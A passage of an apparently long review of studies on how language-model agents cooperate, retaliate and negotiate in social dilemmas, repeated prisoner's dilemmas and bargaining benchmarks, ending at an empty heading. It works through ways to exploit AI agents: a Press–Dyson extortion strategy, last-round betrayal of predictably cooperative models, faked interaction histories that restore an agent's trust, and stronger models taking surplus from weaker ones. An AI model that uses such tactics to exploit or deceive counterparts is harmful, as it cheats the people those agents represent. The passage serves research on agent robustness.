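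Members of the sanctioning institution could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing other agents. Each token spent gave a rewarded agent one token or took three from a punished agent. If all agents kept these 20 tokens, each would earn a total of 52 a round when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed. Sanctioning is also a dilemma, because one agent spends the tokens and the whole group benefits from any extra cooperation.

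| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
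| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The four non-reasoning models contributed more than any of the reasoning models, and they tended to become more cooperative over time. Llama matched the average of 18.3 tokens that people contributed in an earlier experiment, although the people relied mainly on punishment and all the models preferred rewards. Among the reasoning models, cooperation collapsed between o1-mini agents, o3-mini stuck to fixed contributions at low and medium effort, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperating and defecting.

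The three o3-mini rows complicate the conclusion that reasoning makes agents selfish, because o3-mini contributed more but earned less as its reasoning effort increased. At high effort, its payoff fell below the 40 tokens that agents would get if nobody contributed. Punishment accounts for this, since each token spent on it destroys four in total, while rewards only move tokens between agents. Without punishment, average contributions of 12.6 tokens would have given each agent about 47.5 tokens a round, so punishment must have reduced each agent's payoff by more than 10 tokens. However, the high-effort and o1-preview results each come from a single run.

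Every agent also had to justify its decisions, so the non-reasoning models wrote some reasoning too. The study therefore mainly compares models with different training, and is weaker evidence on whether writing out reasoning changes a decision. In their justifications, agents in the defecting pattern appealed to Nash equilibrium and free-riding much more often than agents in the cooperative pattern. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff", although the prompt, like Li and Shirado's, had set no goal.

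### Do newer models still differ?

Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models nearly always defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model they tested, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In their prisoner's dilemma, it averaged 0.72 points, though it could have secured at least 1 by defecting. The other models averaged between 1.06 and 1.28, partly by defecting when it cooperated. In some replies, GPT-4o correctly identified the dominant action and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

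The evidence that models defect even without reasoning is fairly weak, because only Gemini 3 Flash answered without any reasoning. The other non-reasoning models had to think step by step. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models on earlier models' reasoning traces, in which case a model could defect without reasoning first.

Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise points, which may also matter. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in repeated games, and the sample prompt does not set this goal. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently defected in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games but cooperated about 70% of the time in Affonso's repeated games. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of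 the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

Reasoning made almost no difference to cooperation in Affonso's within-model comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5% with it, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by half a percentage point. Which company made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation than reasoning ability did.

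Models that answer without reasoning do not reliably cooperate either. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout always contributed to a public good when it saw no history of play, but only about 70% of the time when it saw a long history. The very large drops that Li and Shirado found may therefore be typical of certain models from 2024 and 2025 rather than a general effect of reasoning.

### Is defection a mistake?

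Li and Shirado see the drop in cooperation as a failure of social intelligence, by which they mean the ability to make decisions that lead to the best outcomes through interaction with others. Li argues in PsyPost's *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior* that AI systems should do more than optimise for individual gain. The opposing view is that the reasoning models are playing the game correctly, because contributing is a mistake if only a player's own points matter and the players never meet again.

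Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot games fit the second view, since the prompt states the goal and defection achieves it. Li and Shirado's prompt leaves both the goal and the future open. Suppose a model wants only points for itself, and the other three players will contribute until someone stops. Contributing earns 200 points a round, while stopping earns 250 once and 100 a round after that. If the chance of another round is always δ (delta), contributing is at least as good when

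200 ≥ 250(1 − δ) + 100δ,

which means that δ must be at least one third. But the prompt does not say how likely another round is, or how the other players will behave. Neither choice is clearly wrong.

The 10-round games give more support to Li and Shirado. An o1 agent could have contributed in the first round and continued only if the others joined in, risking 50 points for a possible gain of 100 in every later round. The four agents could see one another's choices but missed most of that gain. Defecting may still have been each agent's best response to the others' behaviour, but as a group they did badly by their own standard, points earned.

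Li and Shirado suggest that models cooperate spontaneously because training with human feedback rewards prosocial answers, and that reasoning makes them greedy because reasoning techniques originated in zero-sum games such as poker. The second explanation is doubtful, since DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training, for example, involved no opponent. A simpler explanation may be that a model that analyses a well-known game step by step is likely to reach the textbook solution, which is to defect.

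More cooperation is also not always better for everyone. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents may cooperate in ways that harm outsiders, as sellers do when they collude to keep prices high.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

If defecting is a player's best choice in a game, changing the game may be better than changing the agent. Tewolde and colleagues tested four mechanisms for changing the game and proved that each can make cooperation an equilibrium, even among purely selfish players. De Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma can illustrate how these mechanisms work. In that game, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the other player gets 2.

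When a game is repeated, players' choices now can affect their later payoffs. Suppose each player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever, and that there is always an 80% chance of another round, as in the benchmark. Cooperating earns 5 points a round over an expected five rounds, or 25 in total. Defecting earns 7 immediately and an expected 12 afterwards, or 19 in total. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%.

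Reputation works in a similar way when partners change every round. Each player sees the new partner's record, so a defector can expect punishment from strangers. But a player who defects to punish a defector can look just as bad. A well-designed rule therefore counts a defection against a player only if the victim was in good standing, which requires information about the victim's past.

A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. The table shows the agent's payoff.

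| Agent's choice | Counterpart delegates | Counterpart defects | Counterpart cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Defect | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Cooperate | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the counterpart delegates too. An agent that delegates can cooperate without the risk of being the only one to do so.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects must pay the other 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 4 instead of 7, which is less than the 5 from cooperating. Cooperating also earns more against a defector (5 rather than 3), so it is now the dominant strategy.

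In the benchmark, the agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which one to use. The table gives average payoffs across four social dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. "After selection" refers to a simulated population in which models that earn more gradually replace those that earn less.

| Mechanism | All models | After selection | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning on | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning off |
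|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.32 | – | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Reputation (also earlier partners' records) | 0.23 | – | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.14 |

Contracts and mediation worked best, and changing the mechanism affected Gemini's payoff far more than turning on its reasoning did. Selection drove out the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism, but favoured cooperation when there was repetition, mediation or contracts.

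Reputation worked poorly, and adding the extra information it requires in theory seemed to make it worse. The models were less willing to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so making cooperation rational does not guarantee that agents will cooperate.

Contracts also exposed players to a new kind of loss, because payments between players can raise one player's score while lowering another's. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. The margins of error are wide, but Tewolde and colleagues also observe that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" when contracts were available.

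## Are reasoning agents harder to exploit when the game is repeated?

In a single round, an agent can avoid exploitation only by defecting. If it will meet the same counterpart again, it can cooperate now and base its next move on what the counterpart does. The simplest such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the counterpart's previous move.

Tit-for-tat limits how much a player can be exploited. In de Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a counterpart that defects while a tit-for-tat player cooperates gets 7 points to the player's 2. To restore cooperation, the counterpart must then cooperate while the player defects, which erases the 5-point lead. The counterpart can therefore never finish more than 5 points ahead, however long the game lasts.

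*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested language models against 240 classical strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models did as well as the best-known strategies or better. They retaliated against defection but were also forgiving, and they adapted quickly when an opponent changed strategy mid-game.

A counterpart can exploit such an agent by cooperating just often enough to make the agent's cooperation worthwhile, while keeping most of the gain. Constant defection works poorly because the agent soon stops cooperating.

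### How an extortion strategy works

William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies of this kind in 2012. Suppose the extortioner wants its gain above the 3 points of mutual defection to be three times the agent's gain. For each round, let

*D* = (extortioner's payoff − 3) − 3 × (agent's payoff − 3).

*D* is positive when the extortioner gets more than its target share and negative when it gets less, so the extortioner needs *D* to average zero. It can achieve this by basing its chance of cooperating only on the previous round.

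| Extortioner's last move | Agent's last move | Payoffs (extortioner, agent) | *D* | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | Cooperated | 5, 5 | −4 | 9/13 |
| Cooperated | Defected | 2, 7 | −13 | 0 |
| Defected | Cooperated | 7, 2 | 7 | 7/13 |
| Defected | Defected | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner cooperates next with probability 1 + *D*/13 if it has just cooperated and *D*/13 if it has just defected. Dividing by 13 keeps these probabilities between 0 and 1. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the expected change from one round to the next is *D*/13 in both cases. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the extortioner's cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so *D* must also average zero whatever the agent does.

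Against an agent that always cooperates, only the first and third rows of the table can occur. If the extortioner cooperates in a fraction *c* of rounds, then

*c* = (9/13)*c* + (7/13)(1 − *c*),

which gives *c* = 7/11. The extortioner averages (7/11) × 5 + (4/11) × 7 = 63/11 points a round, or about 5.73. The agent averages (7/11) × 5 + (4/11) × 2 = 43/11, or about 3.91. Their gains above 3 points are 30/11 and 10/11, which is the intended ratio of three to one.

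In a long game, an agent facing this strategy does best by cooperating every time. It always receives a quarter of the two players' total gain, and that total is largest when it always cooperates. If it always defects instead, both players get 3. This lowers the agent's score by 0.91 points a round and the extortioner's by 2.73.

A tit-for-tat agent also ends up with 3 points a round. Once both players have defected in the same round, neither will be the first to cooperate again. If the extortioner opens by defecting, the tit-for-tat agent cooperates in only about two rounds on average before both defect.

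### Do reasoning models give in to extortion?

De Melo and colleagues had each model play 20 rounds against scripted counterparts, which the prompt described as people from an online pool. Some counterparts used an extortion strategy like the one above, possibly with different probabilities. Others used a generous strategy that always rewarded cooperation and was lenient toward defection. The researchers also varied what the model knew about the counterpart's reputation and which facial expressions the counterpart showed after each round.

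| Counterpart | Older models' cooperation | Newer reasoning models' cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 74.4% | 91.2% |
| Extortionate | roughly 20–26% | 17.7% |

The range for the older models is an estimate. The paper reports 33.4%, but it gives the same figure, with the same margin of error, for cooperation with counterparts who had a bad reputation. A rate of 33.4% would also put average cooperation across both strategies at 53.9%, which is too high. Cooperation averaged 54.6% with the most favourable facial expressions and 43.6% with the least favourable, which puts the overall average below 51%. The averages by reputation and expression together imply a figure between 20% and 26%. The older models' averages also appear to include people from an earlier experiment.

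If the estimate is right, the newer models were only slightly less willing to cooperate with extortioners than the older ones. The larger change was that they cooperated more with generous counterparts. They were more selective, whereas Li and Shirado found a general fall in cooperation in one-shot games.

Of the simple rules, tit-for-tat best fit how all three newer models played against extortioners with a good or unknown reputation. Their play with generous counterparts nearly always fit constant cooperation. They played more suspiciously when the counterpart had a bad reputation, and Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 then mostly defected against extortioners throughout.

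The newer models did resist one form of manipulation better. Some extortioners showed regret after taking advantage of the model. When such a counterpart had a good reputation, Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned the counterpart's "likely regret" as a reason to cooperate again. In the same condition, Gemini 3 noticed the regret but defected anyway, and planned to cooperate again only if the counterpart did. Facial expressions affected the older models' cooperation but had no overall effect on that of the newer models. A counterpart can show regret without changing its behaviour, so an agent that accepts regret in place of better behaviour is easy to exploit.

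These comparisons are between generations of models, so they cannot show that reasoning caused the differences. Affonso provides a closer test by measuring how often models cooperated right after the other player cooperated or defected. The first two rows below compare results with thinking off and on.

| Models | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off → on | 68.5% → 67.9% | 5.1% → 3.7% |
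| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off → on | 54.0% → 50.1% | 11.1% → 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 54.8% → 50.7% | 8.8% → 22.8% |

The last column shows how often a counterpart could defect and still receive cooperation in the next round. Thinking made Gemini somewhat less forgiving and hardly changed Claude. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, forgave defection far more often than DeepSeek-V3. Tewolde and colleagues found that reasoning barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's payoff in repeated games. There is therefore only weak evidence that reasoning at the moment of decision protects an agent in these games.

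### When is it worth refusing?

De Melo and colleagues' extortioners followed fixed scripts, so refusing to cooperate could not win better terms from them. An agent stuck in mutual defection with the extortioner derived above gets 9 points over three rounds if it keeps defecting. If it switches to cooperating and keeps doing so, it gets 2 points in the first round and an average of 3.62 and 3.86 in the next two, for a total of 9.48, and the advantage keeps growing. Against an extortioner that cannot change, an agent therefore earns less by refusing to cooperate, unless the game is about to end.

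In the examples that de Melo and colleagues print for an extortioner with a good reputation, the explanations from all three newer models give self-protection or discouraging further exploitation as the reason for defecting. None includes an estimate of what the model would earn by giving in. However, the models had seen only one round at that point and could not have known what strategy they were facing.

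Refusal makes more sense if the counterpart can learn. The agent loses 0.91 points in each round it refuses, but if the extortioner eventually gives up and cooperates fully, the agent gains 1.09 points in each later round, because it gets 5 instead of 3.91. Five rounds of full cooperation make up for six rounds of refusal. The extortioner also has a strong reason to give up first, because it loses three times as much as the agent in the standoff.

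The case for refusing is stronger still if counterparts know in advance how the agent behaves.

| Agent's known policy | Counterpart's payoff from extortion | Counterpart's payoff from full cooperation | Agent's payoff if the counterpart chooses the better of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 5.73 | 5 | 3.91 |
| Cooperates only with cooperators | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Always defects | 3 | 2 | 3 |

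A counterpart would extort the first agent and cooperate with the second. It could do even better against the first by always defecting, which would earn it 7 points a round and leave the agent with 2. Refusal helps the second agent only because that agent also rewards cooperation, since an agent that refuses everyone gives its counterpart no reason to behave better.

Refusing an extortioner counts as resisting exploitation only if the counterpart can adapt or others will learn how the agent behaved. Otherwise, the agent just loses points by refusing. For a model that many people use as their agent, refusing is probably the right policy even if it loses points in some games, because counterparts can learn from one copy how the others will behave. Similar reasoning applies to verbal threats, although it also matters whether the counterpart will carry them out.

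### Retaliating when it makes no sense

An agent that retaliates out of habit can also hurt itself. De Melo and colleagues tested for this with a harmony game, in which cooperation is always the better choice. A player who cooperates gets 8 points if the counterpart cooperates and 7 if it defects, while a player who defects gets 7 and 3 in the same two cases. Answering defection with defection therefore reduces the agent's payoff from 7 to 3.

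The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time. They often matched the counterpart's behaviour as though they were still playing a prisoner's dilemma. The three newer models cooperated in every round, although each played only one game per condition.

With thinking effort set to the minimum, the newer models still cooperated in every condition, with one exception. Claude 4.6 switched to defection in round 5 against a counterpart that had defected four times in a row, partly to gain "leverage" over it. More reasoning might have prevented this mistake. But the newer models did so well with minimal thinking that much of their improvement probably came from training, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge. Reasoning also didn't guarantee success. None of the six open models they tested, including two thinking models, always cooperated in the harmony game.

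### Exploiting an agent in the last round

When both players know which round is the last, they can defect in it without risking retaliation. If both are sure to defect in the last round, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. In a 20-round game, two players who follow it defect in every round and get 60 points each, instead of the 100 each they could have had by cooperating throughout.

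The models that De Melo and colleagues tested behaved very differently in the last round against generous counterparts. These percentages combine all reputations and facial expressions.

| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 100% cooperated | Claude 4.6: 100% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 72% | GPT-5.2: 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 73% | Gemini 3: 61% |

GPT-5.2 defected in all 90 games, even when it predicted that the counterpart was very likely to cooperate, so it was not simply protecting itself. Gemini 3 cooperated in 26 of 30 games with counterparts who had a good reputation (the paper's text says it always did) and in 9 of 30 with those who had a bad one. Both generations of Claude cooperated in every game, which suggests that their behaviour here has more to do with Anthropic's training than with reasoning.

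A counterpart that knows which model it is facing can use that knowledge. Suppose the agent cooperates for the first 19 rounds and then, in the last round, does what Claude 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did.

| Agent's last move | When the counterpart defects | Counterpart's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates (Claude 4.6) | Never | 100 | 100 |
| Cooperates (Claude 4.6) | Round 20 | 102 | 97 |
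| Defects (GPT-5.2) | Never | 97 | 102 |
| Defects (GPT-5.2) | Round 20 | 98 | 98 |
| Defects (GPT-5.2) | Rounds 19 and 20 | 100 | 95 |

Claude cooperates predictably in round 20, so the counterpart can defect and gain 2 extra points while Claude loses 3. GPT-5.2 protects itself by defecting in round 20, but a counterpart that expects this has no reason to cooperate in round 19, and GPT-5.2 can then end up with fewer points than Claude. GPT-5.2 could respond by defecting even earlier, but this would end the cooperation that earned both sides most of their points. An agent can therefore do better by accepting a small loss in the last round than by trying to avoid it. This would not hold if the last round mattered much more than the others, as when a supplier builds trust with small orders and then fails to deliver a very large one.

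Affonso's study of 25 models found similar differences in 10-round games. The prompt told the models how many rounds there would be.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
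| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

These averages cover several games and many scripted opponents, including some that always defect, so they understate how often Claude cooperates with a cooperative partner. They are also rough, because all of these models except GPT-5 Nano faced each opponent only once per game. Even so, the sudden drop in round 10 is clear for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, so a model does not need reasoning training to play the last round differently.

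Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but notes that they may just not apply backward induction. The study also describes their kind of cooperation as robust to endgame exploitation, which is true for Claude's partners, who need not fear betrayal in the last round. Claude itself is more exposed, because a partner can betray it at no risk.

However, a counterpart should be careful about relying on such results. Affonso groups Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3 Pro as a model that defects at the end, but when de Melo and colleagues tested Gemini 3, they used the Flash version, and it cooperated in most last rounds against generous counterparts. The two experiments used different prompts and counterparts, and a model's endgame behaviour evidently depends on such details.

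### When agents remember too much

An agent needs some memory to reciprocate, but a long memory can prolong old conflicts. *The Memory Curse* tested seven open models in four games, each played between copies of the same model for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. It varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80.

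The agents in these games had to reason before choosing. The researchers removed this chain of thought by telling the models to output only an action. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, the same in 7 and lower in 4. Many of the differences were small, but some were very large.

| Model | Game | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
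| Llama 3.3 70B | Trust game | 6.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Traveler's dilemma | 8.0% | 85.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Public goods | 50.3% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Traveler's dilemma | 100% | 66.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Public goods | 53.0% | 0% |

In the trust game, each player gets 10 points a round if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. Llama, playing a copy of itself, averaged 10 points without reasoning and 4.66 with it. Neither copy was set up to exploit the other, so reasoning lowered both copies' scores without protecting either from exploitation. The researchers suggest that a chain of thought often lists past defections, which makes another easier to justify.

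Reasoning had a different effect when the history was short. In the prisoner's dilemma with no visible history, the seven models cooperated between 2.7% and 81.7% of the time with reasoning and at least 87% of the time without it. When they could see one past round, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time, even with reasoning. The models that reasoned seem to have cooperated reliably only when they could see how the other player had behaved, which is sensible protection against exploitation. But when they could see a long history, a few early defections kept them from returning to cooperation.

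Another test paired an agent that saw only the last two rounds with a copy that saw the last 80. In the trust game, the Llama 4 Scout agent with the short memory cooperated 32.3% of the time, while the copy cooperated 4.2%. An agent that forgets quickly is better at repairing cooperation but also keeps offering it to a partner that rarely returns it.

The content of the history mattered more than its length. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation, Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. This suggests that a counterpart able to tamper with an agent's records might regain the agent's trust without earning it.

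The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning that focused on future benefits. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rose from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma, although all the training examples came from the public goods game. This suggests that reasoning does not have to destroy cooperation and that its effect depends heavily on what the model reasons about. But the trained model played only against copies of itself, so its near-constant cooperation could mean that it learned to value future benefits or that it stopped responding to defection. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing it against an opponent that tries to exploit it.

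## Does reasoning win better terms in negotiation?

In most of the games discussed so far, players could only cooperate or defect. In a negotiation, the two sides also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and either can walk away.

In the earlier example, the reservation prices were $60 for the seller and $100 for the buyer, which left a surplus of $40. At a price *P*, the buyer's share of it is

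(100 − *P*) / (100 − 60).

At $80 each side gets half, and at $70 the buyer gets three quarters. As long as they negotiate only over price, each dollar one side gains comes from the other.

The buyer and seller can sometimes increase the surplus by negotiating over more than the price. Suppose delivery tomorrow is worth an extra $15 to the buyer and costs the seller $5. Including it raises the surplus from $40 to $50, and at a price of $90 each side gains $25 instead of $20. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from business-school exercises, follows the negotiation literature in calling this creating value, as opposed to claiming it.

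An agent's average payoff depends on how often it reaches a deal, how large the surplus is and what share of the surplus it gets. Reasoning could lead to more deals and larger surpluses but still leave the agent with a poor share.

### Negotiating with a copy

*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) tests models on three games in English, German and Italian, with reasoning on and off. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a set of items that they value differently. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of objects, and the two must make their grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, two players must agree on which items to keep aboard a sinking balloon within a weight limit, and neither knows how much the other values each item.

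The scores below run from 0 to 100 and average all games and languages.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 |

GPT-5's score improved by 31.4 points, about half of its original score, not by 31.4% as stated in the paper's abstract. The cost also rose by nearly 400% according to the abstract, but in the main text it is almost four times the cost without reasoning, which would be an increase of nearly 300%.

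The Llama and Qwen rows each compare two separately trained versions of a model. Llama's reasoning version was further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Hakimov and colleagues suspect that this training caused the drop. About a third of that version's reasoning traces repeated the same thought or action at least three times, and some German traces switched between several languages. But Qwen-3 repeated itself in 60% of its traces and still played well.

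GPT-5's and Claude 4's gains also came from different games. In English, reasoning raised GPT-5's score in Deal or No Deal from 32.3 to 87.9. Claude 4 already scored 90.1 in that game without reasoning, and most of its improvement came from the balloon game, where its score rose from 26.2 to 83.8. The balloon game requires a lot of arithmetic, and all the scores also depend on how often a model followed the rules, so part of the improvement may not come from better bargaining.

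A larger problem is that each model played only against a copy of itself. When reasoning was on, both sides had it, so the scores measure how well the pair did together. They can't show whether a reasoning agent would get a better or worse deal from an agent that doesn't reason.

One of the study's own examples shows what such a score can miss. There are one book, two hats and two balls to divide.

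| | Book | Each hat | Each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to player A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to player B | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The players agreed that A would take both balls and a hat, worth 9 points, and B would take the book and the other hat, worth 7. This division is Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Giving B everything would also be Pareto-efficient, with 10 points for B and none for A, because B would lose points by giving anything to A. In half of the Deal or No Deal games, the score measured only this kind of efficiency, so a player could get nothing without lowering the score. The balloon game's score does penalise unequal results, but it doesn't show which player did better.

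*PieArena* used self-play, which is suited to measuring how much value two negotiators create together. In a job-offer exercise, 23 pairs of business students achieved an average of 87.4% of the possible joint surplus. GPT-5 achieved 96.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 75.4%. Adding prompts that made each agent track both sides' preferences and plan its tactics before every message raised Claude to 90.3% and Gemini to 86.0%, but hardly changed GPT-5's result. Such planning seems to help most when a model does not already do it, much as Jia and colleagues suggested for one-shot games.

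Hakimov and colleagues also cite a large competition that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues ran in 2025 between negotiating agents designed by people. They credit chain of thought with more consistent results in the negotiations over several issues. But people who told their agents to reason step by step may also have written better instructions in other ways, so the competition can't easily isolate the effect of reasoning.

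### The same seller, with and without reasoning

A fairer test of individual advantage keeps the counterpart the same and changes only the agent's reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, although they mainly aimed to train a better buyer. Each buyer negotiated the price of each of 128 Amazon products four times with a seller run by a small Qwen3-30B model.

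The buyer's reward is its share of the surplus, so paying $80 in the example above earns 0.5. Failing to agree earns 0, and offering more than the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. In some cases the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so the right choice was to walk away. Each cell gives the result with reasoning off, then on.

| Buyer | Deals reached | Share of surplus when a deal was reached | Offered over budget | Average reward |
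|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% → 91.8% | 42.9% → 43.8% | 0.8% → 0% | 0.354 → 0.402 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.9% → 91.8% | 32.9% → 32.7% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.261 → 0.324 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1% → 77.5% | 40.3% → 34.9% | 0.4% → 0.2% | 0.286 → 0.234 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.4% → 67.0% | 12.7% → 17.2% | 9.8% → 0.8% | −0.063 → 0.117 |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.9% → 66.8% | 5.0% → 9.5% | 25.4% → 6.3% | −0.218 → −0.007 |

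Reasoning raised the average reward for four of the five buyers, but most of the improvement did not come from better prices. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek reached more deals on almost the same terms. If GPT-5.4's share had stayed at 42.9%, it would still have gained about four fifths of its improvement by making more deals and no longer exceeding its budget. About nine tenths of Qwen3-30B's improvement came from exceeding its budget less often. GPT-OSS-120B got worse prices when it reasoned.

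Even with reasoning on, GPT-5.4 left more than half of the surplus to a far weaker model. The comparison probably understates the effect of reasoning somewhat, because the required reply format included a short private block where buyers could plan a little even with reasoning off.

The seller made a much bigger difference. When GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort was the seller, the GPT-5.4 buyer's reward with reasoning fell from 0.402 to 0.182. Without reasoning, the same buyer earned 0.146, and DeepSeek earned about 0.12 either way.

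### Stronger models take more

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied unequal negotiators on a much larger scale, with more than 5,000 games and 30 models. The models divided items, bargained over treaties and decided which shared projects to fund. The researchers measured general ability by LMArena rating, which is based on people's votes between pairs of model replies. They separately varied the reasoning budget.

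More capable models increased the total gain and took more of it from weaker counterparts. Results shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of today's leading models. Larger reasoning budgets, however, did not reliably bring better terms. Another version of the abstract adds that greater general ability does not always help either when the players' interests conflict strongly.

Calling a result exploitative requires a standard of fairness. For the first two games, a Princeton thesis with the same title (2026) uses the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over walking away. If the buyer in the price example gains *x* dollars, the seller gains 40 − *x*, and the product *x*(40 − *x*) is largest when each gains $20. According to *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024), one principle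 behind the Nash solution is that players in identical positions should get the same payoff.

A stronger agent that takes $30 of the $40 gets $10 more than its fair share of $20. That $10 measures what it actually took from the weaker agent, which may be much less than the weaker agent's exploitability.

The game also matters, but the two accounts of the work differ on how. The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and treaty negotiation, while the later abstract describes treaty bargaining as the game most robust to differences in ability.

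Switching to a more capable agent can therefore leave the other side worse off even if the total gain grows. For example, if the total gain rises from $40 to $50 but the other side's share falls from a half to a third, its gain drops from $20 to about $17.

By contrast, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues compared models with human negotiators in *LLM Rationalis?* and found that more capable models did not negotiate better. However, they tested only four models, far fewer than thirty.

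More capable models can also take longer to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before accounting for delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the flagship models were the slowest at 3.25. If a deal loses 10% of its value with each round of delay, a $40 surplus is worth $32.40 by the third round. After accounting for delay, the agents lost about a third of the possible surplus.

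### Knowing what the other side wants

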